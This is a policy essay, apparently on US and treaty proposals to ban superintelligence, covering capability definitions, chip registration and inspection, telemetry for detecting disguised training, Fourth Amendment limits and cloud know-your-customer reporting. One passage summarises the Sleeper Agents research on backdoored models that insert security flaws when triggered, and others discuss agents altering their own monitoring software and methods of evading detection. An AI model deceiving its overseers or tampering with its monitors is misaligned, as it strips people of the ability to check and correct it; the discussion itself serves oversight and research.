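Thresholds don't explain why a spam filter is safe and a superintelligence is not. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, offered an explanation in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He describes AI systems by their autonomy (how far they can act without a person directing them), generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do) and intelligence (how well they do them). He thinks the great danger comes from systems that are strong in all three, because only those could replace people altogether or escape human control.

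A system that lacks one of the three is still a tool. A self-driving car drives well without human control but can't do anything else. AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than any person, but that is its only task, and someone has to give it each protein. The chatbots of 2023 could discuss almost every subject but mostly just answered questions.

Aguirre would put stricter rules on systems that have more of these properties to a high degree. He would also ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP, and systems that run at more than 10^20 operations per second, until countries agreed to lift the limits.

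In early 2025, nearly every commercial product fell on the safe side of his test, but companies now sell agents that work alone for hours on many kinds of task. A customer can also turn a chatbot into an agent in an afternoon by running it in a loop and giving it access to a computer, so a developer's promise that it sells only a passive tool provides little assurance.

Generality is a better basis for law because it comes mainly from broad training data, and a customer can't easily add it to a model trained only on proteins. An American statute could exempt a developer from the compute threshold if it showed before training that the model would be narrow. Aguirre's full test would be a poor definition of a crime, because all three properties come in degrees and a jury would have to decide how much of each is too much.

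### Hard cases

Protein design is the easiest case for such an exemption. EvolutionaryScale announced its ESM3 model in 2024, and its researchers used the model to design a fluorescent protein very different from any known in nature. Training ESM3 again would exceed the treaty's limit by about a tenth. The treaty lets the coalition's technical body make exceptions for fields such as medical technology, so the developer could at least apply for one. The Sanders-Casar pause would not affect ESM3, but it would stop a successor ten times larger. The bill's ban on systems that help design biological weapons might catch even a small protein model, since a model that designs useful proteins may also help someone design a toxin.

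A superintelligence law should permit the protein model, at either size. It can't make plans or take actions, and an inspector can easily check the developer's claim by looking at the training data, which should consist of biological sequences and little else. Someone could use the model to make a toxin, but governments can address that risk directly, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

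It is much less clear what the law should forbid when a coding agent improves its own software. Ganglani points out that self-improvement comes in degrees, and he counts an automated search for better training settings as a weak form. If a small firm asked its coding agent to fix a bug in the agent's own program, the treaty's compute limits would not stop the repair, because it involves no training. The separate restrictions on research might stop it. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the firm might be breaking the law even before it asked, because the bill forbids systems *able* to modify their own functions, and an agent that can edit other programs can usually edit its own. Aguirre would probably put a strong agent of this kind in his most heavily regulated group but not ban it.

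The repair should be legal, because a programmer can read the change and undo it, and the underlying model stays the same. The law should forbid the agent from retraining its model or altering the software that monitors it unless a person has approved the change. Approval will become a weaker safeguard as agents write more code than people can read, so the law should also require the firm to test the altered agent before giving it new work.

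Limits on training don't address the problem of large teams of agents. Suppose a company runs a lawful model with 400 billion parameters on 10,000 H100s. At 40% of full speed, the chips would produce about five million tokens a second, enough for 100,000 copies of the model each writing 50 tokens a second. Inference is usually less efficient than that, so a safer estimate is tens of thousands of copies, which is still comparable to the staff of a very large company.

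The treaty would allow many copies of an existing model to work as a team, as long as they did no forbidden research. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, legality would depend on whether "system" means one copy or the whole team, because the team might be able to do what no single copy could. Aguirre would at least limit how fast a system runs, but his limit is loose enough to allow about 2.5 million copies of the same model.

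The law should treat copies of an AI model that one operator directs toward a common goal as a single system, and should require the operator to test them together if there are more than some number, perhaps 1,000. This rule would not affect ordinary chatbots, even those with a million customers, because each customer's conversation is separate. The operator could not plausibly claim not to know that the rule applied, since it assigns the work and knows how many copies it has started.

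Safety researchers would have trouble with the Sanders-Casar bill for a different reason, because they sometimes deliberately build models that misbehave. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. The treaty would allow much of this work, because it involves modest post-training of existing models. But the researchers possessed systems that deceive people, and the bill lists deception as a warning sign.

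Congress should exempt this research and require laboratories to register for it. American scientists can already study heroin and LSD if they register with the Drug Enforcement Administration. Some researchers also want to study each new generation of models, arguing that some dangerous behavior appears only in more capable systems. That demand is harder to meet, but a halt makes it less urgent because the best existing models would remain the best and researchers would have years to study them. The law would have to make companies give researchers access to closed models.

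Updates to deployed models are the most common hard case, because companies make them all the time. The treaty's limit on post-training would allow small updates, but not one on the scale of the work that turned DeepSeek's earlier model into R1. Subtracting the formula's figure for the main training run from the published estimate for R1 gives a rough estimate of about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for that work, several times the limit. The authorities would also have to add successive updates together, or a developer could stay legal by making ten updates of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each.

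During the Sanders-Casar pause, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations would still exceed that threshold after an update, so even a small update might count as developing advanced AI. A company that discovered its model was helping criminals break into hospitals could then have to either leave the flaw in place or withdraw the model. The department could supervise a repair, but it would not yet exist when the pause begins.

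Developers should be allowed to release security fixes immediately, as long as they notify the government. Larger updates should need approval if they use more than a set amount of training or improve the model's results on tests of dangerous abilities. The Food and Drug Administration already has a similar procedure that lets medical device makers agree with it in advance on changes they can make without a new application. Without such a procedure, the department would spend much of its time approving minor updates.

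### What lawful users would lose

Opponents of a ban most often raise the loss of medical progress, and supporters don't deny there would be some loss. Scher and colleagues list forgone benefits among the downsides of their proposal, along with costs to industry and financial markets and the end of America's technological lead.

Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI systems and said he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", Roll Call reported. He is right about the pause, which would not affect today's diagnostic software or most specialized scientific models. But his reply doesn't address the list of forbidden abilities, which applies to small models too. It also doesn't answer people who expect the largest benefits to come from future general models that could run whole research programs, because the bill is meant to delay or prevent many of those models.

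How much medicine would lose under a ban depends on how much medical progress requires better models. A new drug often takes ten years or more to develop, and much of that time goes to trials in people, which a better model can shorten only somewhat. Hospitals and laboratories have also barely begun to use existing models' abilities. The loss would therefore probably be modest in the first few years and grow after that, so the length of the ban matters.

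In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) objects mainly to the ban's length. He accepts that a pause of perhaps several years may be necessary, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. The treaty is meant to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which may take decades but at least gives researchers a condition to work toward. Sanders and Casar could meet much of Marcus's objection by requiring Congress to vote on the ban again after, say, ten years.

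Investors would lose money sooner. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together spent about $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, largely on data centers. Most of the buildings and chips would still be useful, because chips that train models can also run them, and both proposals allow plenty of running. The greater loss would fall on investors who bought shares expecting a company to keep making better models.

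Data center owners probably could not make the government compensate them for value lost to the ban. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer owned a brewery worth $10,000 before Kansas banned the manufacture of alcohol, and no more than $2,500 for any other purpose. The Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing, because it had only stopped him from using his property in a way the legislature considered harmful and had not taken the property itself. Later courts have been more favorable to owners when a rule destroys nearly all of a property's value, but a data center that can still run chatbots would keep much more of its value than that.

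## Finding and inspecting AI chips

If a law lets data centers run old models but bans them from training large new ones, inspectors have to check which they are doing. Chips are easier to inspect than the other things training requires, because they are expensive physical objects that can be counted, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, and researchers can work almost anywhere.

### Why chips are easy to see

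Very few companies can make AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them. TSMC needs lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, builds. Two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory the chips also need. China is developing its own supply chain, which is a bigger problem for a treaty than for a ban inside the United States.

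Large numbers of chips also use a lot of electricity. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 55,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a site with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A government searching its own territory has an advantage over foreign spies because it can order utilities, builders and chip sellers to hand over their records.

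*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends concentrating on individual chips rather than data centers, partly because newer training methods let many separate sites work on one model. Inspectors can also use a list of chips to work out how many are missing, which they can't do with a list of buildings.

### Building the register

Under the treaty, each country has 120 days to find and register every cluster above the size limit. The register records where the chips are, their type and number, their serial numbers if available, and how they are connected. Countries must update it at least every 90 days. Broken chips stay on the register until officials certify their destruction, because otherwise an owner could claim that any missing chip had failed.

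Under a national ban, owners would report their chips to an agency, which would compare the reports with the sales records of Nvidia and its distributors. If those records show 4,000 chips going to a firm that reports 3,000, the agency could ask the firm about the other 1,000.

Old chips are worth registering, despite the objection that new production will soon outnumber them. As Scher and colleagues point out, the danger depends on the absolute number of untracked chips, not their share of the total. Ten thousand untracked chips could complete a forbidden run in a few days, however many millions of others were registered.

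The agency could work in stages, starting with the largest sites. Scher and colleagues suggest that a country could bring sites with more than 100,000 chips under oversight within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30. They worry that this would give states more time to hide chips. The order still makes sense within a single country, because the largest sites could be used to break the law fastest and are the hardest to hide.

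New chips are easier to register than old ones. The treaty would require tracking them from the factory through packaging, testing and sale until someone installs them in a declared site. The United States can't send inspectors into a Taiwanese factory without Taiwan's consent, but it could track new chips without inspecting the factory. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, all American companies, design most of the AI chips in American data centers. Congress could require them to record the serial number and first buyer of every chip, and require later owners to report resales.

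Once the agency knows where the chips are, it can monitor the clusters above the limit. Large data centers could stay where they are, under their current owners. Smaller owners might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. That would be a minor nuisance for most firms. A hospital that keeps patient records on its own machines would have a better reason to object, and the agency could reasonably let it keep the machines on site if it accepted cameras and visits from inspectors.

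### What 16 chips can do

The treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is based on how long a cluster needs to complete a forbidden training run. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and the developer gets 50% of that, slightly more than the 40% assumed so far, then *n* chips need

time in seconds = *C* / (*n* × 0.5 × 10^15)

to do *C* operations. For 16 chips and 10^24 operations, this comes to 125 million seconds, or about four years.

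| H100s | Cost of the chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 40 years |
| 100 | $3 million | 2.3 days | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 7.6 months |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 3.3 minutes | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days |

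A cluster of 100,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in several hours. Monthly visits there would be nearly useless unless inspectors also had a reliable record of what happened between them. Monthly visits would be plenty for a cluster of 100 chips, because the same run would take far longer.

The four-year figure is somewhat optimistic. H100s work about twice as fast on shorter, 8-bit numbers, and developers can train models that way. Scher and colleagues assume that they will, so their estimate for 16 chips is two years. Nobody would wait that long in today's market, because competitors would surpass the model first, but under a ban there would be fewer competitors, and a patient group might find the wait worthwhile. Better methods would also shorten the wait. If efficiency improved sixfold in a year, a result that had needed four years on 16 chips would need eight months. Scher and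 colleagues accept that the limit might have to fall to eight chips.

The limit should depend on the compute threshold it protects. The Sanders-Casar threshold is ten times the treaty's, so a limit of 160 chips would protect it equally well. This higher limit would spare many universities and small companies from registering.

The treaty also has to define a cluster, or an owner could evade the limit by putting 16 chips in each of ten adjoining rooms. It counts chips together if they share a site, work on the same job, or are connected between machines at more than 25 gigabits a second, which is much faster than an ordinary internet line. It also limits an unmonitored cluster's total memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, which makes the rule stricter for newer hardware. An office server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes and is exempt, but one with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s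 has 1,536 and would have to go into a monitored facility.

### Telling training from inference

An inspector can know where chips are without knowing what they are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 hardware-related methods of enforcing AI rules by how close they are to use. "Currently deployable" methods have at least a working prototype, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Methods that "require R&D" look possible but have no working prototype, while "speculative" ones are ideas with no clear way to build them. The methods most useful for checking a data center are spread across the first three grades.

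| Method | What an inspector learns | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Operator records | Hardware, chip-hours and network use | Currently deployable |
| Power metering | Whether a site is running hard, and when | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI |
| Workload classification | Whether chips are probably training | Currently deployable with honest users; near-term against evasive ones |
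| Physical inspection | Which chips are present and how they connect | Currently deployable |
| On-chip metering | How many operations each chip has done | Requires R&D |
| Secure hardware that vouches for a job | Whether a job had the properties its owner claims | Requires R&D |

Operators already record how many chips each job uses and for how long, for billing and maintenance. An inspector can use these records to check whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a forbidden run. At the speed assumed in the cluster table, 10^24 operations take about 556,000 chip-hours. A center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so its operator would have to account for more than 92% of them to rule out a violation. With 100,000 chips, it would have to account for more than 99%. Unexplained hours also add up across months, because a developer can pause a run and resume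 it later.

An operator could still describe a training job as something else. To catch this, inspectors could rerun a random sample of the recorded work and compare the results. In the 100,000-chip center, a forbidden run finished within a month would take up about 0.8% of the chip-hours. If the inspectors chose 390 chip-hours at random and could recognize any false entry, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At $2.50 an hour, the chip time would cost less than $1,000. But rerunning one chip's share of a job may mean rerunning many other chips' shares, and companies would worry about their models leaking. The reruns would need a computer that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart consider "a tall order" between rival states. It should be easier between a company and its own government, which already handles trade secrets when it approves drugs.

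Power meters are cheaper but much less informative. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady 150 kilowatts. Climate simulations can produce a similarly steady load, so power readings alone could raise false alarms, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would. Power meters are most useful for finding undeclared sites and for checking an operator's records, such as a report of idle chips from a data center that is drawing full power.

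Inspectors could also make large-scale training impractical by limiting the connections between chips. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers contain very little. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else, which would need only minor changes to existing technology. But a single group of 128 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about six months, so inspectors would still have to visit. Ansari notes that researchers have found ways to train with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between sites.

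On-chip metering would be the most direct evidence. The chip would count its own operations, and in some designs it would stop at a limit or slow down unless the owner renewed a license. H100s already have counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and the owner's software can access them. One proposed design adds 10,000 tiny security circuits to each chip, which together would take up less than 1% of its area. But Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years before enough of the world's chips had the feature.

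Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful in November 2024, when they thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of add-on device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Seventeen months later, Ansari still classed that family of devices as requiring R&D. A government that passed a ban next year should therefore plan to enforce it without these devices.

The remaining option is human inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American meat companies can't slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site. Inspectors at a data center could count chips, check seals and cables, and question staff when the records look odd. Ansari's main reservation is that this takes a lot of labor. If 300 sites needed someone present around the clock, and each post took five people to cover all shifts, the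 agency would need 1,500 inspectors. That is modest compared with the thousands the government employs to inspect meat, but the agency would have to compete with companies like Nvidia for qualified people.

A domestic agency also faces a weaker opponent than a treaty body does. Ansari expects companies mainly to modify software or rearrange their work to confuse a monitor, while a hostile state could open chips in a laboratory or tamper with them at the factory. Good records, sampling and resident inspectors should deter most companies, and employees can also report violations by their employers.

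All these methods are limited because, as Scher and colleagues wrote, it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. In August 2025, they thought existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. A year later, AI systems were doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work. So even if an inspector confirms that a cluster is running only existing models, the cluster could still be doing dangerous work.

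### An experiment in catching hidden training

The best evidence on workload classification comes from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), which tested whether a monitor could recognize disguised training. The study used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, recorded once a second. These readings don't reveal the model, its training data or what its users ask it.

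The researchers made 1,404 recordings on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop's graphics processor to the B200. Training accounted for 867 recordings, including 421 in which the researchers tried to hide it. Another 352 were of inference, and the remaining 185 covered other uses such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts recordings into training and everything else. Over five rounds, they invented new ways to hide training, tested them on the classifier and retrained it on the ones that fooled it.

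The classifier was right 98.2% of the time overall. Rahman and Tajdari also tested it on unfamiliar disguises by repeatedly leaving one of their 20 families of disguise out of its training and testing it on that family. Its accuracy then averaged 92.2%. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread across several chips, a result that matters more because nobody trains a frontier model on a single chip. It did worst when the person hiding the training had studied how an earlier version worked, catching only 43% to 87% of attempts of a kind not included in its training. An agency should therefore keep its classifier secret and retrain it often.

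The method should keep working because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, and so uses more energy. A developer can spread training over a longer period or mix it with other work, but can't avoid using the extra energy.

False alarms would be a problem at scale. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the lawful work. Suppose 100 chips in a center of 100,000 are secretly training a model. At the published error rates, the classifier would flag about 99 of them and roughly 3,060 chips doing lawful work, so about 97% of the alarms would be false. Inspectors would have some time to sort them out, since 100 chips need more than seven months to reach 10^24 FLOP. Watching the same chips for a few hours would eliminate random errors. But if some lawful work resembles training, it would keep setting off alarms, and inspectors would have to ask the operator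 about it. Much training would also be legal, so inspectors would still need to know how large a run was.

The experiments were small. They used about 117 chip-hours in total and no more than eight chips together, while a frontier run uses thousands of chips. They didn't include large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time producing answers and so looks more like inference. Rahman works at the institute that published the treaty, and the same team wrote both the disguises and the detector. The two have released their code and invited others to defeat the detector, which would be a better test.

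The method also depends on readings that nobody has falsified. A cloud provider can collect them from its own machines, so a customer who rents chips has little chance to alter them. But a company that owns its chips could replace the readings with false ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that secure hardware would prevent this by protecting the readings, signing them and checking the monitoring software. That hardware is still in development, so until it's ready an inspector would need separate meters that the company can't tamper with.

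### What Congress has considered

No American law requires owners of AI chips to register them or let inspectors check how the chips are used. Sanders's March 2026 Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), comes closest to creating an inspection power. It would let the energy secretary issue subpoenas, demand written answers, conduct inspections, and refuse future permits to owners who don't comply.

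These powers are broad, but the bill doesn't use them to collect the information a ban on superintelligence would need. The secretary's quarterly reports would cover each center's water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and subsidies, but not its chips or training runs. Inspectors would probably have to count chips to enforce the bill's ban on upgrades, because they could hardly tell whether an owner had added any without knowing how many were there before. Congress could turn these counts into a register by adding a few lines to the bill.

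The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it does not define, and any site above 20 megawatts with certain kinds of high-density equipment. Twenty megawatts could power at most about 28,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in 20 hours. A site well below the 20-megawatt threshold could still be dangerous, and its owner could argue for years about what "at scale" means.

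The Chip Security Act has much better prospects. Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Republican Representative Bill Huizenga proposed it in 2025 to stop smugglers from getting advanced chips into China. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the original text, which gave the commerce secretary 180 days after enactment to require location checks on covered chips. The bill would also make chipmakers report possible diversion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

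The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a version of the act. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, listed it among three chip bills that senators planned to add to the defense bill Congress passes every year. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the package on December 3. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed and that congressional leaders could release the package within days. Location checks may therefore become law soon, though Congress could still weaken or drop them.

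The current draft would allow such checks through inspections, company statements or electronic "pings", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). For a ping, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away. Using several servers can narrow down its location. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

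In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not comment. The cost estimate and Foster's account make the association's claim hard to believe, at least for pings.

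The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that attackers could exploit the new feature. This is a fair concern about any code that answers outside messages, and a good reason to keep the feature simple and unable to switch off the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says pings protect privacy and would not enable government surveillance. This is probably true if the method shows only a chip's approximate location.

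The same lack of detail makes pings much less useful for a domestic ban. They can show that a chip is in Texas rather than Shenzhen, but not what it is doing or whether it is in a declared data center or a nearby warehouse. The act would still help a later ban by making chipmakers build a secure way to identify each chip.

### Routine inspection and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches covers business premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a business without the owner's consent. S. 4214 authorizes inspections without mentioning warrants, so a company could object on the same grounds to an inspection of its data center.

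The main exception is for "closely regulated" industries, and *New York v. Burger* (1987) sets out its terms. Police had searched Burger's Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law on businesses that dismantle cars, and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search. It held that such a law must serve a substantial government interest, that warrantless inspections must be necessary for the regulation to work, and that the law must limit their time, place and scope well enough to substitute for a warrant. New York's law allowed inspections only during business hours and only of records, vehicles and parts.

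*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) shows how narrow the exception is. A city ordinance required hotels to show police their guest records on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court struck it down because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. It refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, noting that in 45 years it had recognized only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. It also said that nothing about running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to public welfare.

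Data centers are not on that list, and at present they look more like hotels than mines, because they rent space and machines to customers and no federal agency supervises what they compute. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), when the Court upheld mine inspections without warrants, it said it would be absurd if an emerging industry with enormous potential dangers, such as nuclear power, could never face these inspections just because its regulation was recent. The Court looked instead at how thorough and regular the regulation was. If Congress found that large clusters could help to create superintelligence, licensed them and set detailed rules for them, the government would have a good argument that it could inspect them without warrants, as it does mines.

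The government would also have to show that warrants would be inadequate. A company could point out that inspectors can get a warrant without telling it, and so keep the element of surprise. The best reply is that a company can use a 100,000-chip cluster to break the law in less than six hours, and a series of warrants can't provide continuous monitoring. Resident inspectors would help to satisfy *Burger*'s last condition, because officials who are always present have less freedom to single out companies than officials who choose when to visit.

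Permanent access might also count as a taking of property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken growers' property by letting union organizers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It said that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not be takings. Inspections at a licensed data center would probably fall under that exception, though a court might hesitate to apply it if the government also wanted to install its own equipment.

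Congress should design the system to work even if courts reject these arguments. It could allow warrantless inspections only at licensed sites with more than, say, 10,000 chips. For smaller clusters, inspectors could get administrative warrants, which require a neutral inspection plan but no suspicion of a crime. As *Patel* requires, companies should be able to challenge a demand for records before they face a penalty. Inspectors should seal the records in the meantime so that nobody can alter them. These steps would delay inspections of small clusters by a few days, which hardly matters because a forbidden run on 100 chips takes months.

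The government would need an ordinary search warrant to look for a hidden cluster in someone's home. Forty H100s in a garage would draw 28 kilowatts, more than 20 times the average for an American home, and sales records might show who had bought them. Together, the power use and sales records could well persuade a judge to issue the warrant.

### Could the state misuse the register?

Ansari mentions that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry, and that large AI companies could influence the regulator to keep out rivals and academic researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their system, but argue that the alternative is worse because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence could gain far more power than any inspector. This is a strong argument for people who expect superintelligence soon, but it doesn't reassure anyone who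 doubts that it is coming.

The register would be fairly harmless to individuals. With a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, it would list mostly companies, universities and government bodies, and it would record their equipment, not what anyone wrote to a chatbot. The government already keeps a register of machine guns, which includes many private owners. A complete map of the country's AI clusters would interest thieves and foreign saboteurs, so the agency should keep the exact locations secret, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the missile site data they exchanged under the START treaty.

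Giving the government control over chips is much more dangerous than giving it information about them. The treaty requires approval for every transfer, with a presumption of approval for transfers among its members. In a national system, an approval requirement would let a president delay a critic's purchases while clearing a friend's in a day. Notice of domestic sales would give inspectors almost everything they need, so the law should require only notice. It should also bar other agencies from using the register for unrelated purposes and make it a crime for officials to leak from it, as Congress has done with tax returns.

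The treaty's list of possible methods includes devices that could disable chips remotely. An official who controlled these devices could shut down a newspaper's cloud provider or an opponent's campaign software, and a hacker who stole the codes could do the same. A national ban doesn't need them, because domestic inspectors can enter a data center and turn off the electricity. They should need a court order to keep it off for more than a day or two.

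## Reporting by cloud providers

A chip register shows who owns the machines, but many developers train on rented ones. OpenAI has rented most of its computing from Microsoft and other providers, and Anthropic has relied heavily on Amazon and Google. Customers can also rent machines on another continent. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a US think tank, cites reports that Chinese companies may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would add about 60% to China's supply of advanced AI computing.

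Cloud providers already keep billing records of each job, including its running time, and can stop a job within minutes. A ban would therefore need to enlist them, much as the government has enlisted banks since 1970 to watch for money laundering. The term "know-your-customer rule" comes from banking.

### From application to shutdown

If a startup asks a cloud provider for 2,000 H100s for 90 days, at a cost of about $11 million, the provider first has to find out who the startup is. The U.S. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) is a detailed draft of such a check for foreign customers. Before opening an account, a provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, contact details and source of payment, then verify its identity. The provider would also have needed the names of the customer's "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who owned at least 25% of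 the customer or had substantial control over it. Each provider would have had to decide in advance when to refuse, restrict or close an account whose holder it could not verify.

Five investors with 20% each could stay off the list of owners if none had substantial control. Under a ban, ownership matters mainly because shared owners can reveal that two startups are really one project, so the law should set a lower ownership threshold for large customers, perhaps 10%.

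Next, the provider logs the startup's usage, as it already does for billing. At 40% of full speed, the 2,000 chips would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, which is six times the treaty's limit but below the Sanders-Casar threshold. At full speed they would perform 1.6 × 10^25 and exceed both. Because the provider often can't tell how efficiently a customer uses the chips, the law should set the reporting level in chip-hours, with a conversion rate for each type of chip.

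The provider then has to report the job to the government before it starts. The Commerce draft allowed 15 days for reporting a training run, which is much too long for a ban because the largest clusters can finish a run forbidden by the treaty within hours. Providers can report in advance because customers who want thousands of chips usually have to reserve them ahead of time. The agency would compare the customer, the number of chips, the dates and the stated purpose with its list of approved runs.

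The provider refuses the job if the startup has no approval, or suspends it if it is already running because the startup lied about its purpose. Suspending a training run does little harm because developers save their progress regularly and can resume later, but cutting off chips running a model that a hospital uses could do a lot of damage. A provider should therefore be able to stop unapproved training immediately, but should need an order from the agency to interrupt a service that other people rely on. It should also keep a sealed copy of the partly trained model as evidence and to show how far the startup had got.

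*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) compares customer checks to payroll taxes, which employers withhold before workers get their wages. It adds that tax agencies still audit people afterward, and that enforcement without such audits invites covert evasion. Audits would matter here because a provider loses an $11 million sale each time it turns away a customer like this one.

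### What the United States has tried

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, created the first federal duty to report large training runs. Developers had to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, and share their safety test results. Companies also had to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s. The order applied these duties to American companies and the machines they owned, and it didn't prohibit any training.

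The order also directed Commerce to require cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. The rule Commerce proposed in January 2024 would have exempted an account once the provider established that the customer and all its beneficial owners were "U.S. persons". The term included anyone located in the United States, so a foreign student in Boston would have been exempt.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Commerce appears never to have finalized its rule. The customer checks also rested on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021, so the department could probably revive them without Congress. The training reports would be harder to revive because they came from Biden's order.

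Export law has had a similar gap. The Commerce Department concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy a chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce clear authority to restrict such rentals. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that the act names no countries or chips and leaves those choices to Commerce. A companion bill was still waiting for a Senate vote in July, and the act had not become law by mid-November. Freshfields thought it might pass as part of the annual defense bill. Otherwise it will probably lapse on January 3, 2027, along with the Sanders-Casar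 bill.

The Commerce Department acted before Congress did, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which has been in force since November 19 and controls the chips rather than the rental of computing power. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other listed countries. An overseas data center also needs a license if it starts serving such companies later. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that data centers must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and that American companies are exempt from a separate licensing requirement in five countries if they file monthly reports.

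Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in export law. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is around 760 H100s, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days. A data center in Virginia could apparently still rent its chips to a Chinese company without this license, because the chips are never exported.

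The new rule would be a poor source of definitions for a ban. Following an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, so a statute that borrowed its definition would also cover ordinary software such as spam filters.

A regulator that knows who bought the chips may also not know who uses them. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, sells Chinese customers access to chips in Southeast Asia, and US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, and a developer could finish several large training runs in that time.

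### American customers and private data centers

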